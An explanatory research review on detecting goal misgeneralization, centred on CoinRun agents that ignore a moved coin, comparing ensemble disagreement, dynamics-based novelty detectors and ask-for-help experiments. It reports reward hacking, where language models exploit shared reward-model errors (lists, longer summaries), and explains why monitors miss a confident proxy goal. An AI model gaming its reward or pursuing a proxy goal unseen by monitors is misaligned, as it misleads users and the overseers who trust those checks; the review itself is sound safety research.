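A test on language models comes closer to a proxy goal. The researchers pretrained a model five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences were. They measured how closely the models' associations between professions and gender matched American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models performed similarly on the original task. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, while accuracy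 stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%.

Reliance on a shortcut can therefore vary a lot between runs that look the same in training. But every correlation in those ranges is positive, so all the models relied on the shortcut to some extent. If CoinRun agents varied like this, some might have a stronger tendency than others to head for the wall, but all of them might still run past the coin.

### A missing shortcut and a misleading one

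Wimmer and colleagues directly tested how shortcuts affect disagreement. They trained small networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9. As a shortcut, they used red, green or blue to mark an image's group, colouring the whole image in some training sets and only one corner pixel in others. The colour was present in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images.

They then tested ensembles of three networks on uncoloured zeros, which none of the networks had seen in training. Ensembles trained without a colour shortcut showed varying amounts of entropy and disagreement. When the whole image was coloured in 95% or 100% of training examples, each network was almost certain of its answer, but the networks contradicted one another on most test images, and disagreement was close to its maximum. Colouring a single pixel had a similar but weaker effect.

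With five networks instead of three, full-image colour again produced strong disagreement. Five networks cannot all choose different groups when there are only three groups, so the highest possible normalised score was 0.96 instead of 1.

The exception was the single pixel when it was present in every training image. The networks disagreed at first, then began to agree again as training continued, which Wimmer and colleagues describe as a kind of collapse. They also point out that networks can all rely on the same shortcut without disagreeing.

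A strong shortcut made the ensemble disagree more, but this is limited evidence that disagreement can detect goal misgeneralization, because the test digits had no colour. Networks that had relied on colour had little else to use. Those trained with full-image colour in every example were 41% accurate on uncoloured digits from the familiar groups, compared with 97% for networks trained without colour. Without the shortcut, each network relied on whatever else it had learned in its own training run.

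In CoinRun, the wall is still there when the coin moves, so ensemble members that have learned to seek the wall all still have a clear direction to follow. The equivalent test with digits would be a 7 coloured red. Every network that had learned "red means 1 to 3" should give the same wrong answer.

A small model makes the difference explicit. Suppose two answers are possible, A and B, and member $m$ prefers A by

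$$6c + u_m$$

in its logits. The shortcut $c$ is 1 when it points to A, −1 when it points to B, and 0 when it is missing. The remainder $u_m$ varies between runs, and is 3 for three members and −3 for the other two.

If the shortcut is missing, three members give A a probability of 0.95 and two give B a probability of 0.95. Their disagreement is about 0.70 bits, which would set off an alarm. If the correct answer is A but the shortcut points to B, the members' preferences for A are −3 and −9, so all five choose B. Their disagreement is then only about 0.02 bits, which would not set off an alarm even though they are all wrong.

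Ensemble members might start to act differently from one another once they reach the bare wall, where the proxy cue no longer guides them, but by then they have missed the coin.

### What more training data changes

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting novel inputs. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is right, and it shrinks towards zero as training data accumulate and fewer models remain plausible. Inputs from other distributions still exist, so a detector based on this uncertainty gets worse as designers collect more data from the training distribution.

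One experiment used a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. It kept the network's features fixed and used the Laplace approximation to estimate a range of plausible weights for the last layer. As the training set grew, the range narrowed and detection of novel images got worse, approaching that of a single network. The experiment did not use a deep ensemble, whose members can also differ in their features.

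The argument applies differently to goals that the data can never separate. Let $D$ now stand for the rewards an agent has observed on levels with the coin at the wall. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{proxy} \mid D)}{P(\text{intended} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{proxy})}{P(\text{intended})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{proxy})}{P(D \mid \text{intended})}.$$

Both goals predict the same rewards on these levels, so the last ratio is 1 however many levels there are. A learner that followed this rule would never become more certain of either goal. Suppose it began with a probability of 0.7 for the proxy, and a large ensemble were drawn in that proportion, with each member sure of its action. The ensemble would have 0.88 bits of disagreement at the first divergence. If the starting probability were 0.99, the disagreement would be 0.08 bits.

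For such a learner, training on more ordinary levels would reduce disagreement about hazards and routes but not about the goal, making the goal conflict easier to notice. PPO does not follow this rule, though, and nothing ensures that the goals of separately trained agents are distributed according to a sensible prior. If an ensemble's members agree at the coin, the cause may be a strong shared bias rather than the amount of data. Later methods try to overcome such a bias by training the members to disagree.

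### Reward models that share an error

Shared errors are well studied in language models. A *reward model* is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers then train a language model to earn high scores from the reward model. The language model may find answers that score well but are not good, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

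Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent reward hacking. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time in two of the three tasks.

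Combining five reward models helped. In one comparison, the researchers generated several summaries of a Reddit post and kept the one that scored highest. A larger reward model rated this summary above one from the original language model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen it, 87.3% when the choice came from an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% when it came from an ensemble whose members did not. Differences that enter early in training therefore seem to matter more than those added at the end.

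Every member of the ensemble shared some errors. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were in list form. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the answers from language models trained with three of the five reward models, and from those trained with the whole ensemble. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, whichever member supplied the reward.

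Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble estimates uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimates it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They add that Monte Carlo dropout may fail in the same way.

This is close to the shared-proxy argument, with lists or length in place of the wall. The comparison is imperfect because reinforcement learning searches for answers that the reward models overrate, so it will tend to find whatever errors they share, while nobody chooses moved-coin levels to exploit agreement among CoinRun agents. The experiments show that separately trained networks can share a false preference, but not that they usually will.

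*UMM-RM* reviews some later attempts to make ensembles use less computation or have more varied members. One method saves computation by attaching several output layers to one shared network. Another study found that ensembles of this general kind were more effective against reward hacking when their members also had small separate adjustments inside the network. Other researchers average the weights of several reward models into one, which may make its scores more reliable but leaves no members to compare.

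 A single improved reward model does not avoid the problem either, as *UMM-RM* (2025) points out, because it can still inherit a systematic bias.

### Ensembles of agents in Procgen

Disagreement among agents does help in some Procgen games. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained ten PPO policies on 200 levels of each game. They also trained a separate exploration policy, rewarding it for reaching screens unlike those it had just seen. On new levels, their method, ExpGen, takes an action when enough of the ten policies choose it. Otherwise, it follows the exploration policy for a few steps to try to reach a place where they agree.

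ExpGen raised the average score on new maze levels from 5.6 out of 10, for ordinary PPO, to 8.3. In Heist, a game of keys and locked doors, the score rose from 2.4 to 7.4, but in CoinRun it rose only from 8.6 to 8.8. The goal was the same in training and testing, so the gains came from situations where the policies had not learned how to reach it. If ten policies all ran right on a level where the coin had been moved, ExpGen would treat that as a consensus and run past the coin.

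Counting matching actions also confuses disagreement between policies with randomness within each policy. If ten copies of one policy each chose at random between two equally good actions, at least eight would choose the same action only about 11% of the time. The method would often explore, even though the mutual information was zero.

Zisselman and colleagues compared ExpGen with an earlier algorithm, LEEP, which trains each policy on a separate subset of the levels. Splitting the levels can produce more varied policies, but in standard CoinRun every subset would still have the coin at the far right.

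The closest test of disagreement as an alarm comes from Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They trained five PPO agents on a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only obstacle, and tried to predict when an agent was about to fall in. Their score combined the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five value estimates:

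$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma,$$

where the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the influence of each.

When agents had trained on ten levels, adding the standard deviation improved predictions of a fall on the next timestep. It helped less for falls up to ten steps ahead, and less again when agents had trained on 25 levels. An agent in mid-air above lava can no longer save itself, so the most accurate warnings came too late to act on. The agents trained with dropout played worse than the ordinary ones.

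In these experiments, the coin stayed on the right, and the alarm detected a lack of skill. The result may not hold when the coin is moved. If all five critics ignore the coin, as the critic that Langosco and colleagues studied appeared to, moving it would not make them disagree.

A literature search found no experiment that measured ensemble or dropout disagreement in agents already known to pursue a proxy goal. Trinh and colleagues used such an agent, but none of their detectors used an ensemble or dropout. A direct test could train perhaps 20 agents with the coin always at the far right, then run each one alone on levels with the coin on a ledge. The share that ignored the coin would estimate $p$. The experimenter could then let one agent play while the others received the same screens, and compare their disagreement just before the first divergence with their disagreement at the same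 timesteps of a twin episode. If nearly all 20 ignored the coin and disagreement did not rise, the result would strongly support the shared-proxy argument. If several went for the coin, even a small ensemble might give a useful warning.

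## Detecting novelty from how the environment changes over time

Disagreement between agents can reveal a wrong goal only if some of them learned a different one. Other detectors avoid this problem by learning how the environment behaves instead of the agent's goal. Some predict the next observation and flag failed predictions, while others look for unusual patterns in a series of recent observations. Both kinds can detect changed gravity or a broken sensor, but they may miss a moved coin because moving it doesn't change the game's physics.

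### Unfamiliar states and unfamiliar rules

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an agent can leave familiar conditions. In *state-based OOD*, the agent reaches a state that it rarely encountered in training, or one where the outcome is inherently unpredictable. In *environment-based OOD*, the change is in $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. For example, a simulated lunar lander that falls much faster than usual is in an unfamiliar state. If gravity becomes weaker, $T$ has changed, even while the lander's height and speed are ordinary.

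The simplest way to detect changed rules is to train a network to predict the next state on ordinary episodes, then use its error as the novelty score. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, did this with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier observations. A later detector, the *probabilistic ensemble dynamics model* (PEDM), draws several guesses $\hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$ from each of several networks and scores the transition by its distance from the closest one:

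$$S_t = \min_{m,k} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

Computing the score from the closest guess keeps it low when several outcomes would be normal. But the model may also predict well in a state it has rarely seen, and then the detector does not flag that state.

Prashant and colleagues try to detect both unfamiliar states and unfamiliar rules with a *conditional variational autoencoder*. This network compresses the next state into a short code, then reconstructs it from the code and the previous state. It should reconstruct common transitions well and rare ones badly.

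They tested five such autoencoders together on a lunar lander, a four-legged robot, a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. Each environment had 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the agent's actions, and 500 with altered physical properties such as gravity or the length of the pole. In detecting changed rules, the autoencoders had AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.814, compared with 0.648 to 0.799 for PEDM. In detecting unfamiliar states, they scored 0.771 to 0.936. An earlier detector based on dropout scored almost as well on the lander and better on the pendulum, where it had an AUROC of 0.823 against the autoencoders' 0.797.

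### What the guarantee assumes

Prashant and colleagues also guarantee that their detector catches a chosen share of OOD transitions. They record reconstruction errors in the training environment, sort them from smallest to largest, and set the threshold at a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm when all five errors reach the threshold. They state a detection rate of $1 - \delta$, or 95% if $\delta = 0.05$.

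However, this procedure uses no OOD transitions. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 5th percentile of errors on ordinary transitions, so about 95% of those errors exceed it. All five errors exceed it on between 75% and 95% of ordinary transitions, depending on how closely the errors vary together, so the detector would raise false alarms most of the time in familiar conditions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use several autoencoders partly to reduce it.

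The guarantee extends to OOD transitions only under the assumption that they produce errors at least as large as ordinary ones. Even then, requiring all five errors to exceed the threshold can lower the detection rate below 95%. If moving the coin left the errors unchanged, the detector would still flag most steps of the episode, but it would flag the same steps with the coin in its usual place.

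### Patterns that last longer than one step

A disturbance can be almost invisible in any single transition. If a camera has a smudge on its lens, for example, each reading may be only slightly wrong, but the errors will all point the same way. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, designed tests for this kind of problem. They trained agents in noisy environments where the noise at each step was independent of the last. At a random point in a test episode, they kept the noise level the same but made each value depend on an earlier one:

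$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t \quad \text{or} \quad Y_t = \phi Y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh random noise and $\phi$ sets the strength of the dependence. In some tests the noise affected only what the agent observed, and in others it affected the state of the environment.

The DEXTER detector takes the last ten values of each state variable and computes hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It passes these to an *isolation forest*, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. An unusual point tends to be isolated after fewer splits, which gives it a higher score. A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up scores above the normal average over time and sets its threshold so that about 1% of ordinary episodes trigger an alarm.

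*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hundreds of statistics with the average of the ten values and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the previous nine. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER and 4 minutes for PEDM. The table gives the AUROC of each detector in four of the tests. Reacher is a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, and CartPole is the cart with the pole.

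| Disturbance | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole observations, medium noise, linked to previous step | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Reacher observations, medium noise, linked to two steps earlier | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Reacher state, medium noise, linked to previous step | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Reacher actions, severe disturbance | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

PEDM performs close to chance when only the pattern of the noise changes, but it is nearly perfect when each step is badly disturbed. Both studies also used two statistical methods for finding abrupt changes in a data stream as baselines. These scored no higher than 0.53 in the Reacher noise tests.

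Detection delays show the same contrast. In the first test in the table, DEXTER+C raised an alarm after 13.1 steps on average, while a version of PEDM that also accumulated its scores took 133. When Nasvytis and colleagues added severe noise to CartPole's actions, DEXTER+C took 69.4 steps and the accumulating PEDM took 1.7. A ten-step window takes time to fill with unusual values, so these detectors are poorly suited to anything that matters for only a moment.

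### A comparison from 2026

A newer study by Mittag and colleagues (2026) compares fifteen detectors, including PEDM and both versions of DEXTER but not DEEDEE. It tested them in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The main results cover the four disturbances that the researchers could control properly in every environment: sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in all readings, and an actuator that sticks.

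The study's own detector, ACTI, predicts each transition both forwards and backwards in time. It compares the result with what is normal at that timestep, then averages over the last 20 steps. It had the highest AUROC, at 0.958, closely followed by two of its variants. The best of the other detectors was PEDM at 0.917, and DEXTER had 0.905. The average detection delays were 11.1 steps for ACTI, 12.5 for PEDM and 46.4 for DEXTER. DEXTER+C took 131.8 steps, so accumulating scores did not make detection faster here. The researchers recommend a version of ACTI with only the forward model, which had a similar AUROC and reacted about two steps sooner.

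PEDM took much longer to raise an alarm in Mittag and colleagues' earlier benchmark, OOD-RL-Bench, averaging 272 steps out of a possible 334. Its threshold there was the largest error seen on held-out ordinary data. It still had the best average AUROC of eight detectors, at 0.874.

The later study also tested a detector for state-based OOD, which scores how unusual each combination of state and action is. Its AUROC was 0.862, and adding it to ACTI brought no improvement. This may be because nearly all of the four disturbances also disrupt transitions. A moved coin, by contrast, can put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where every transition remains predictable.

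### Applying the distinction to the moved coin

Moving the coin doesn't change how the agent runs and jumps, how the monsters patrol or how gravity works. Touching the coin still ends the level, but in a different place. Whether the rules have changed therefore depends on what the detector counts as part of the state.

Suppose a detector receives only the positions and speeds of the agent and the monsters. An agent that ignores the coin can take the same path in a moved-coin episode as in its twin, where the coin is at the far right. The detector then receives the same numbers and gives the same scores in both episodes until the twin ends at the coin. Before that point, any threshold that flags the moved-coin episode also flags its twin.

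If the detector also receives the coin's position, the level is state-based OOD, because the agent has never been in a state with the coin there. A detector that scores unusual states could respond immediately, but one that predicts the next state could still miss the change, since it is still correct to predict that the coin will stay where it is.

Prashant and colleagues' scheme would also treat the agent's run past the coin as familiar. They class a transition as in-distribution when it is likely under the training rules and the agent's value estimates are certain. A confident agent running towards the wall can meet both conditions.

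The next table shows when three types of detector could respond if the agent ignores a coin on a ledge. It leaves out false alarms.

| Moment | Predictor of the agent's and monsters' movement | Time-series detector on the same data | Predictor of the whole screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin comes into view | No response | No response | Error may rise sharply |
| Goals first diverge | No response | No response | Coin moves across the screen as predicted |
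| Agent reaches the bare wall | Responds only if it also predicts when episodes end | No response yet | Error may rise because the coin is missing |
| Agent keeps jumping at the wall | Responds only if it also predicts when episodes end | Responds as the window fills with jumps that lead nowhere | Predicted ending keeps failing to occur |

The changed ending can't trigger an early alarm, because the agent has to experience it first. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a similar case in a gridworld where lava becomes safe to walk on, but an agent that has learned to avoid it may never find out. Similarly, an agent that never touches the misplaced coin gets no contrary evidence until it reaches the wall, where the expected reward also fails to arrive.

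### Predicting the whole screen

A *world model* predicts the entire scene, including objects that the agent ignores. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) built a detector on DreamerV2, which learns to predict images, rewards and whether the episode will continue. They tested it on changes such as new lava in a gridworld or cars that become invisible in an Atari game.

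Their method needs no hand-picked threshold. The model first describes the current scene using both the history of the episode and the present image. The detector then measures how far this description is from three less informed guesses: one from history alone ($A$), one from neither source ($B$), and one from the image alone ($C$). It raises an alarm when

$$A + C > B.$$

In familiar conditions, history and the image are each a good guide, so $A$ and $C$ are small compared with $B$.

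A coin in the middle of a level should increase $A$, because the agent's history gives no reason to expect one there. But the coin is also hard to predict without the history, so $B$ may increase too, and the alarm depends on which increases more. The model may also fail to represent the coin. If the coin covers 25 pixels of a 64-by-64 screen, it makes up only 0.6% of the image, so leaving it out adds little to the average pixel error that the model is trained to reduce.

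If the model does represent the coin, the signal could be strong but brief. Suppose prediction error on ordinary steps has a standard deviation of 3 bits, because each new stretch of a level is partly unpredictable. If the model gave the coin a probability of 1 in 10,000, the coin's appearance would add $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. With normally distributed errors, a detector that scored only that step would have an AUROC above 0.99.

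Averaging over 20 steps would reduce the coin's contribution to about 0.67 bits. If the ordinary errors were independent, their average would also have a standard deviation of 0.67, and the AUROC would fall to about 0.76. Averaging over 20 steps improved detection in the 2026 comparison, but those disturbances lasted until the end of the episode.

Of the three, only a whole-screen predictor could therefore respond before the first divergence. But it would respond just as strongly to a coin directly in the agent's path, where the goals agree.

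### What the benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks for reinforcement learning change either what the agent observes or how the environment responds. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) alters physical properties or corrupts images. Nasvytis and colleagues call changes to the dynamics "semantic anomalies", although the term does not refer to new categories of object or to goals. Prashant and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward for each state is the same in training and deployment.

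None of the nine disturbances in OOD-RL-Bench changes the goal either. A delay that replaces each observation with one from a few steps earlier comes closest, in that every observation still looks normal by itself. The best detector had an AUROC of only 0.697 on this disturbance. Unlike a moved coin, however, the delay breaks the link between actions and their results.

The nearest equivalent to CoinRun's moved coin is in *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for adaptation. It provides a set of sudden changes for gridworlds, one of which moves the goal object from its usual fixed location. The agent's movements work as before, and the goal is still to reach the object. An agent that had learned to go to the old location would face the same conflict as in CoinRun. But NovGrid mainly measures how well agents recover through further learning, and Balloch and colleagues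 leave changes to the reward itself for future work. To use this case to study goal misgeneralization, an experimenter would first have to check that the agent competently heads for the old location instead of getting lost.

Mittag and colleagues ran one check in which only the reward changed, to confirm that their detectors used the intended data. The transition detectors' scores did not change at all. The AUROC of a simple detector that read the reward rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change in reward grew.

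## Experiments in which a CoinRun agent asks for help

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, or from agents that had the intended goal throughout. Trinh and colleagues ran a more direct test by letting a CoinRun agent that had learned to ignore misplaced coins ask an expert for help whenever its action probabilities or latent activations looked unusual. The agent collected more coins with help than without it. But it rarely asked for help when the coin appeared, and asking at random worked at least as well.

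### The weak agent and the expert

The researchers trained two agents with PPO. The *weak agent* learned on ordinary levels, with the coin at the far right. The *expert* learned on levels with the coin in a random place, and stood in for a supervisor who knows the intended goal. For each experiment, they ran the weak agent on 1,000 moved-coin levels. A detector computed a score at every timestep. If the score crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that timestep; otherwise the weak agent did.

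Earlier researchers had trained agents to ask for help, for example by adding a help request to the agent's available actions and giving it its own penalty. Trinh and colleagues wanted a method that designers could add to an already trained agent without knowing anything about the new levels.

The researchers measured the *help rate*, the percentage of timesteps in which the agent asks for help. Help takes up a supervisor's time, but they did not assign a value to that time because it varies so much between applications. Each threshold produces one help rate and one average reward, so a range of thresholds produces a curve. If one method earns a higher average reward than another at the same help rate, it makes better use of the expert.

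Equal help rates can still mean very different amounts of work for the expert. At a rate of 10%, an agent that reaches the coin after 40 steps makes about 4 requests, while one that jumps against the far wall until the 1,000-step limit makes about 100. Comparing methods by help rate therefore favors those that ask late.

### Setting the thresholds

The action scores included maximum probability, maximum logit and entropy, as well as the probability and logit of the action the agent had just sampled from its distribution. Suppose the agent gives running right a probability of 0.97 and jumping right 0.01. Its maximum probability is 0.97 whichever action it samples. The probability of the sampled action is usually 0.97 too, but falls to 0.01 on the rare steps when the agent samples the jump. This score therefore triggers a request when the agent is about to do something its own policy rarely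 does, and would not trigger one when the agent runs past a coin in its usual way.

The researchers set the thresholds at percentiles of the weak agent's scores on ordinary levels. For example, a threshold at the 20th percentile of maximum probability flags the least confident 20% of ordinary timesteps.

On the moved-coin levels, a threshold at the $p$th percentile led to a help rate very close to $p$%. The researchers present this as a check that the thresholds work as intended, but it also suggests that the scores changed little on the new levels. If every threshold flagged the same share of timesteps on ordinary and moved-coin levels, the scores would have the same distribution on both, and the AUROC for telling the two kinds of timestep apart would be 0.5. The match is only approximate, and the expert's actions changed which screens the agent saw, so the AUROC for an agent playing alone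 might be somewhat different.

Matching overall help rates could also hide differences between parts of a level. Suppose the agent asks for help in 10% of all timesteps, spends 30% of its time at the bare wall, and asks in 25% of the timesteps there. It would then ask in only about 3.6% of the remaining timesteps, which include its approach to the coin, compared with 10% on ordinary levels.

For comparison, the researchers trained Deep SVDD, a detector that maps familiar data close to a single point, on observations from ordinary levels. One version received the raw screen, and another received the weak agent's latent activations from the last layer before the outputs. The researchers expected both versions to give higher scores to screens with a coin in the middle, since none had appeared in training.

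### Late requests

All five action scores improved on the weak agent's unaided performance, even at very low help rates, and none was significantly better than the others. In the runs the researchers examined, the agent asked for help most often at the far right wall and rarely when it reached the coin.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent asked for help at the wall because the level had not ended in a reward as expected. The wall may also have been confusing simply because the agent never had to act beside a bare wall in training, where touching the coin at the wall ended the level. PPO therefore had no data for making one action more probable than another in that position.

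In CoinRun, an agent that asks for help only after passing the coin could still earn reward in some episodes if it keeps asking, because it can walk back. Suppose the agent is at the right-hand wall with the coin 40 steps behind it, the expert always moves left, and the weak agent always moves right. If the agent asks in 60% of timesteps, it moves left by an average of 0.2 steps per timestep and reaches the coin after about 200 timesteps. If it asks in only 40%, it stays near the wall.

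Deep SVDD did clearly better than the action scores when applied to the agent's activations, but only very slightly better when applied to raw screens. The researchers suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out from the background, the ground and the monsters.

On these results alone, the activations seem to be the best input for deciding when to ask for help, but the version of Deep SVDD that used them asked for help throughout the level. The researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle. The paper gives no figure, so a weak correlation is still possible.

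### Why asking at random works

The researchers also tried a baseline that asks for help with a fixed probability at every timestep, regardless of what is on the screen. At the same help rates, it did significantly better than the action scores and about as well as Deep SVDD. The Deep SVDD version that used activations came closest to the baseline's performance.

Random requests spread the expert's actions evenly over the episode, so some of them fall in the short period when the agent is near the coin. Suppose the coin is on a ledge, and a single jump by the expert at any of eight consecutive timesteps would be enough to reach it. Asking at random in 10% of timesteps gives a probability of

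$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

that the expert acts in at least one of them. If an action score made the agent ask in only 2% of timesteps near the coin and saved the rest of its requests for the wall, the probability would be 0.15. Such an agent could have the same overall help rate and still pass the coin much more often.

This is why higher rewards do not show that a detector has noticed anything. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent asks at a given timestep, and $b$ the average reward gained by letting the expert act there. If the gains from separate timesteps simply add up, the average gain per timestep is

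$$\mathbb{E}[qb] = \mathbb{E}[q]\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(q, b).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[q]\,\mathbb{E}[b]$ is what the agent gains from having a better player take some of its turns, regardless of which ones. Only the covariance depends on when the agent asks for help. It is positive if the agent asks when help is most valuable, and zero if it asks at random.

For example, suppose an episode has 100 timesteps, and the expert's action is worth 0.5 points at ten timesteps near the coin and nothing elsewhere. With ten requests, a perfect detector gains 5 points, random requests gain 0.5 on average, and a detector that triggers requests only at the wall gains nothing. In a real episode the gains do not simply add up, since one good jump can make the next request unnecessary. But the formula still offers a natural explanation for why requests based on the action scores did worse than random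 requests at the same help rate, which is that they tended to come when help was worth less than average.

Trinh and colleagues' research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarised the paper's answer to whether requests for help can mitigate goal misgeneralization as "mostly yes". The reward results support that summary, but the answer from these experiments is closer to no on whether the agent's own signals reveal the goal conflict.

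A detector that only matches random requests for help might still contain some information about the coin. It could request help at the right moment but make so many useless requests elsewhere that its average falls to the random level, or it could request help for one timestep when the expert needs several in a row. To rule this out, an experimenter has to look at when the requests occur. Trinh and colleagues did this, but they did not compare the timing with that in twin episodes, where the coin is at the far right.

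### Help policies trained on the moved-coin levels

Random requests might have done well because there was little room for improvement. To test this, the researchers used PPO to train two more policies directly on moved-coin levels, rewarding them for getting the coin. They call these policies *skylines*, meaning estimates of the best achievable performance. At each timestep, a skyline chooses between the weak agent's action and the expert's. This training let the skylines learn from experience when the expert's actions helped, an advantage no real detector would have.

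One of the two skylines received the raw screen as input, and the other received the weak agent's latent activations. Both did far better than every other method, including random requests. They also did better than the expert playing alone on the kind of level the expert had trained on. This may be because a policy could combine the weak agent's skill at getting past obstacles with the expert's knowledge of the coin.

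The researchers then measured how often each skyline called the expert.

| Input to the help policy | Help rate with the coin present | Help rate with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The skyline that received raw screens consistently called the expert when a coin appeared in the middle of the level, and never when there was no coin. It evidently learned to recognise the situations in which the weak agent would go wrong. The screen therefore contains enough information for a timely request, and Deep SVDD failed on raw screens because it did not pick out the relevant part.

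The skyline that received activations tended to ask for help near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, and the weak agent often jumped over these coins. Calling the expert at every ledge let the expert choose whether to jump and how far, which often led the agent to the coin. The skyline earned high rewards by learning where coins tend to be, apparently without being able to tell whether one was there.

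Trinh and colleagues conclude from this that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The skyline is better evidence for this than Deep SVDD, which could have missed a coin that the activations do encode. The skyline's reward depended on reaching the coin, so training favored detecting it, and the other skyline showed that a policy based on the coin could be learned from the screen.

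The help rates do not show whether the policy responds to the coin, though. A policy that took no account of the coin could produce both figures if ledges were more common in timesteps without a coin. For example, a policy that asked in half of all timesteps near a ledge would produce them if ledges were nearby in 12.2% of timesteps with a coin and 26.8% of those without. A policy that could detect the coin and had learned to ask less often when it was visible could also produce them. The researchers rejected this second explanation after watching the policy play. Erasing the coin from individual screens and measuring whether the requests changed would be a firmer test.

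It is also possible that the activations contained the coin's position in a form that was faint or hard to extract. Asking at ledges already earned high reward, so PPO might have converged on that rule before reaching a better one. These possibilities matter to anyone who hopes to recover the coin's position with a better detector, but they would not help an operator much, because an unsupervised alarm on the same activations would have an even harder task.

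### How far the result extends

Trinh and colleagues presented this work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and its scope is narrow. They used one game with one change to it, and they describe only one agent, which was weak and trained with a single algorithm. They read its activations only at the penultimate layer, although an earlier layer might have retained more information about the coin, and they tried only one anomaly detector.

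The paper also argues more broadly that PPO fails to capture parts of the world that are not immediately relevant to reward, and that any good method of asking for help must suit the algorithm that trained the agent. The experiment cannot show that PPO is responsible, because it did not include an agent trained by another algorithm. The training levels could be the main cause, since they always placed the coin beside the wall and would have done so for any algorithm.

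The format of the help may also have affected the results. The expert took over for one timestep at a time, which favors random requests if a single jump is often all the agent needs. If a task needed 20 correct actions in a row, an agent that asked at random on 10% of timesteps would almost never get them all from the expert. The researchers propose letting the expert keep control for longer, and letting the weak agent learn from the expert's actions so that it needs less help over time. Such learning might also correct the agent's goal, since each time the expert took over, the agent would see a coin away from the wall.

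Within these limits, the evidence is fairly strong that action probabilities gave no timely warning in this agent. The requests for help came late, were less useful than random requests, and were about as frequent overall as on ordinary levels. All three observations are consistent with an agent that is confident in its proxy goal until it reaches the end of the level. The evidence about the activations is weaker because it depends more on one detector and on the interpretation of one help policy.

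### A wider benchmark with harder levels

The same four researchers later compared methods of asking for help across many more tasks in *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). YRC stands for "yield and request control". At each timestep, a novice agent must decide whether to act or to yield control to an expert. The novice masters its training tasks without the expert, then has to work with it on unfamiliar ones.

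For the preprint, Danesh and colleagues trained and evaluated more than 2,600 policies, using 23 methods in 19 environments. Three environments were small gridworlds, 11 were Procgen games and five were tasks for a simulated robot arm.

Unlike the earlier study, this one charges for help. If $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the ordinary reward and $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per timestep, then each timestep under the expert's control earns

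$$R(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \bar{R},$$

where $\alpha$ is a price between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 8 points over an average of 80 timesteps, so that $\bar{R} = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a novice that collects a coin worth 10 after using the expert for 20 timesteps ends with 9 points. At $\alpha = 1$, leaving everything to the expert earns about zero on average. The researchers repeat the calculation at several prices and score each method by the area under the resulting curve. This measures the amount of help directly, so an agent that waits at a wall and asks 100 times pays for all 100 requests.

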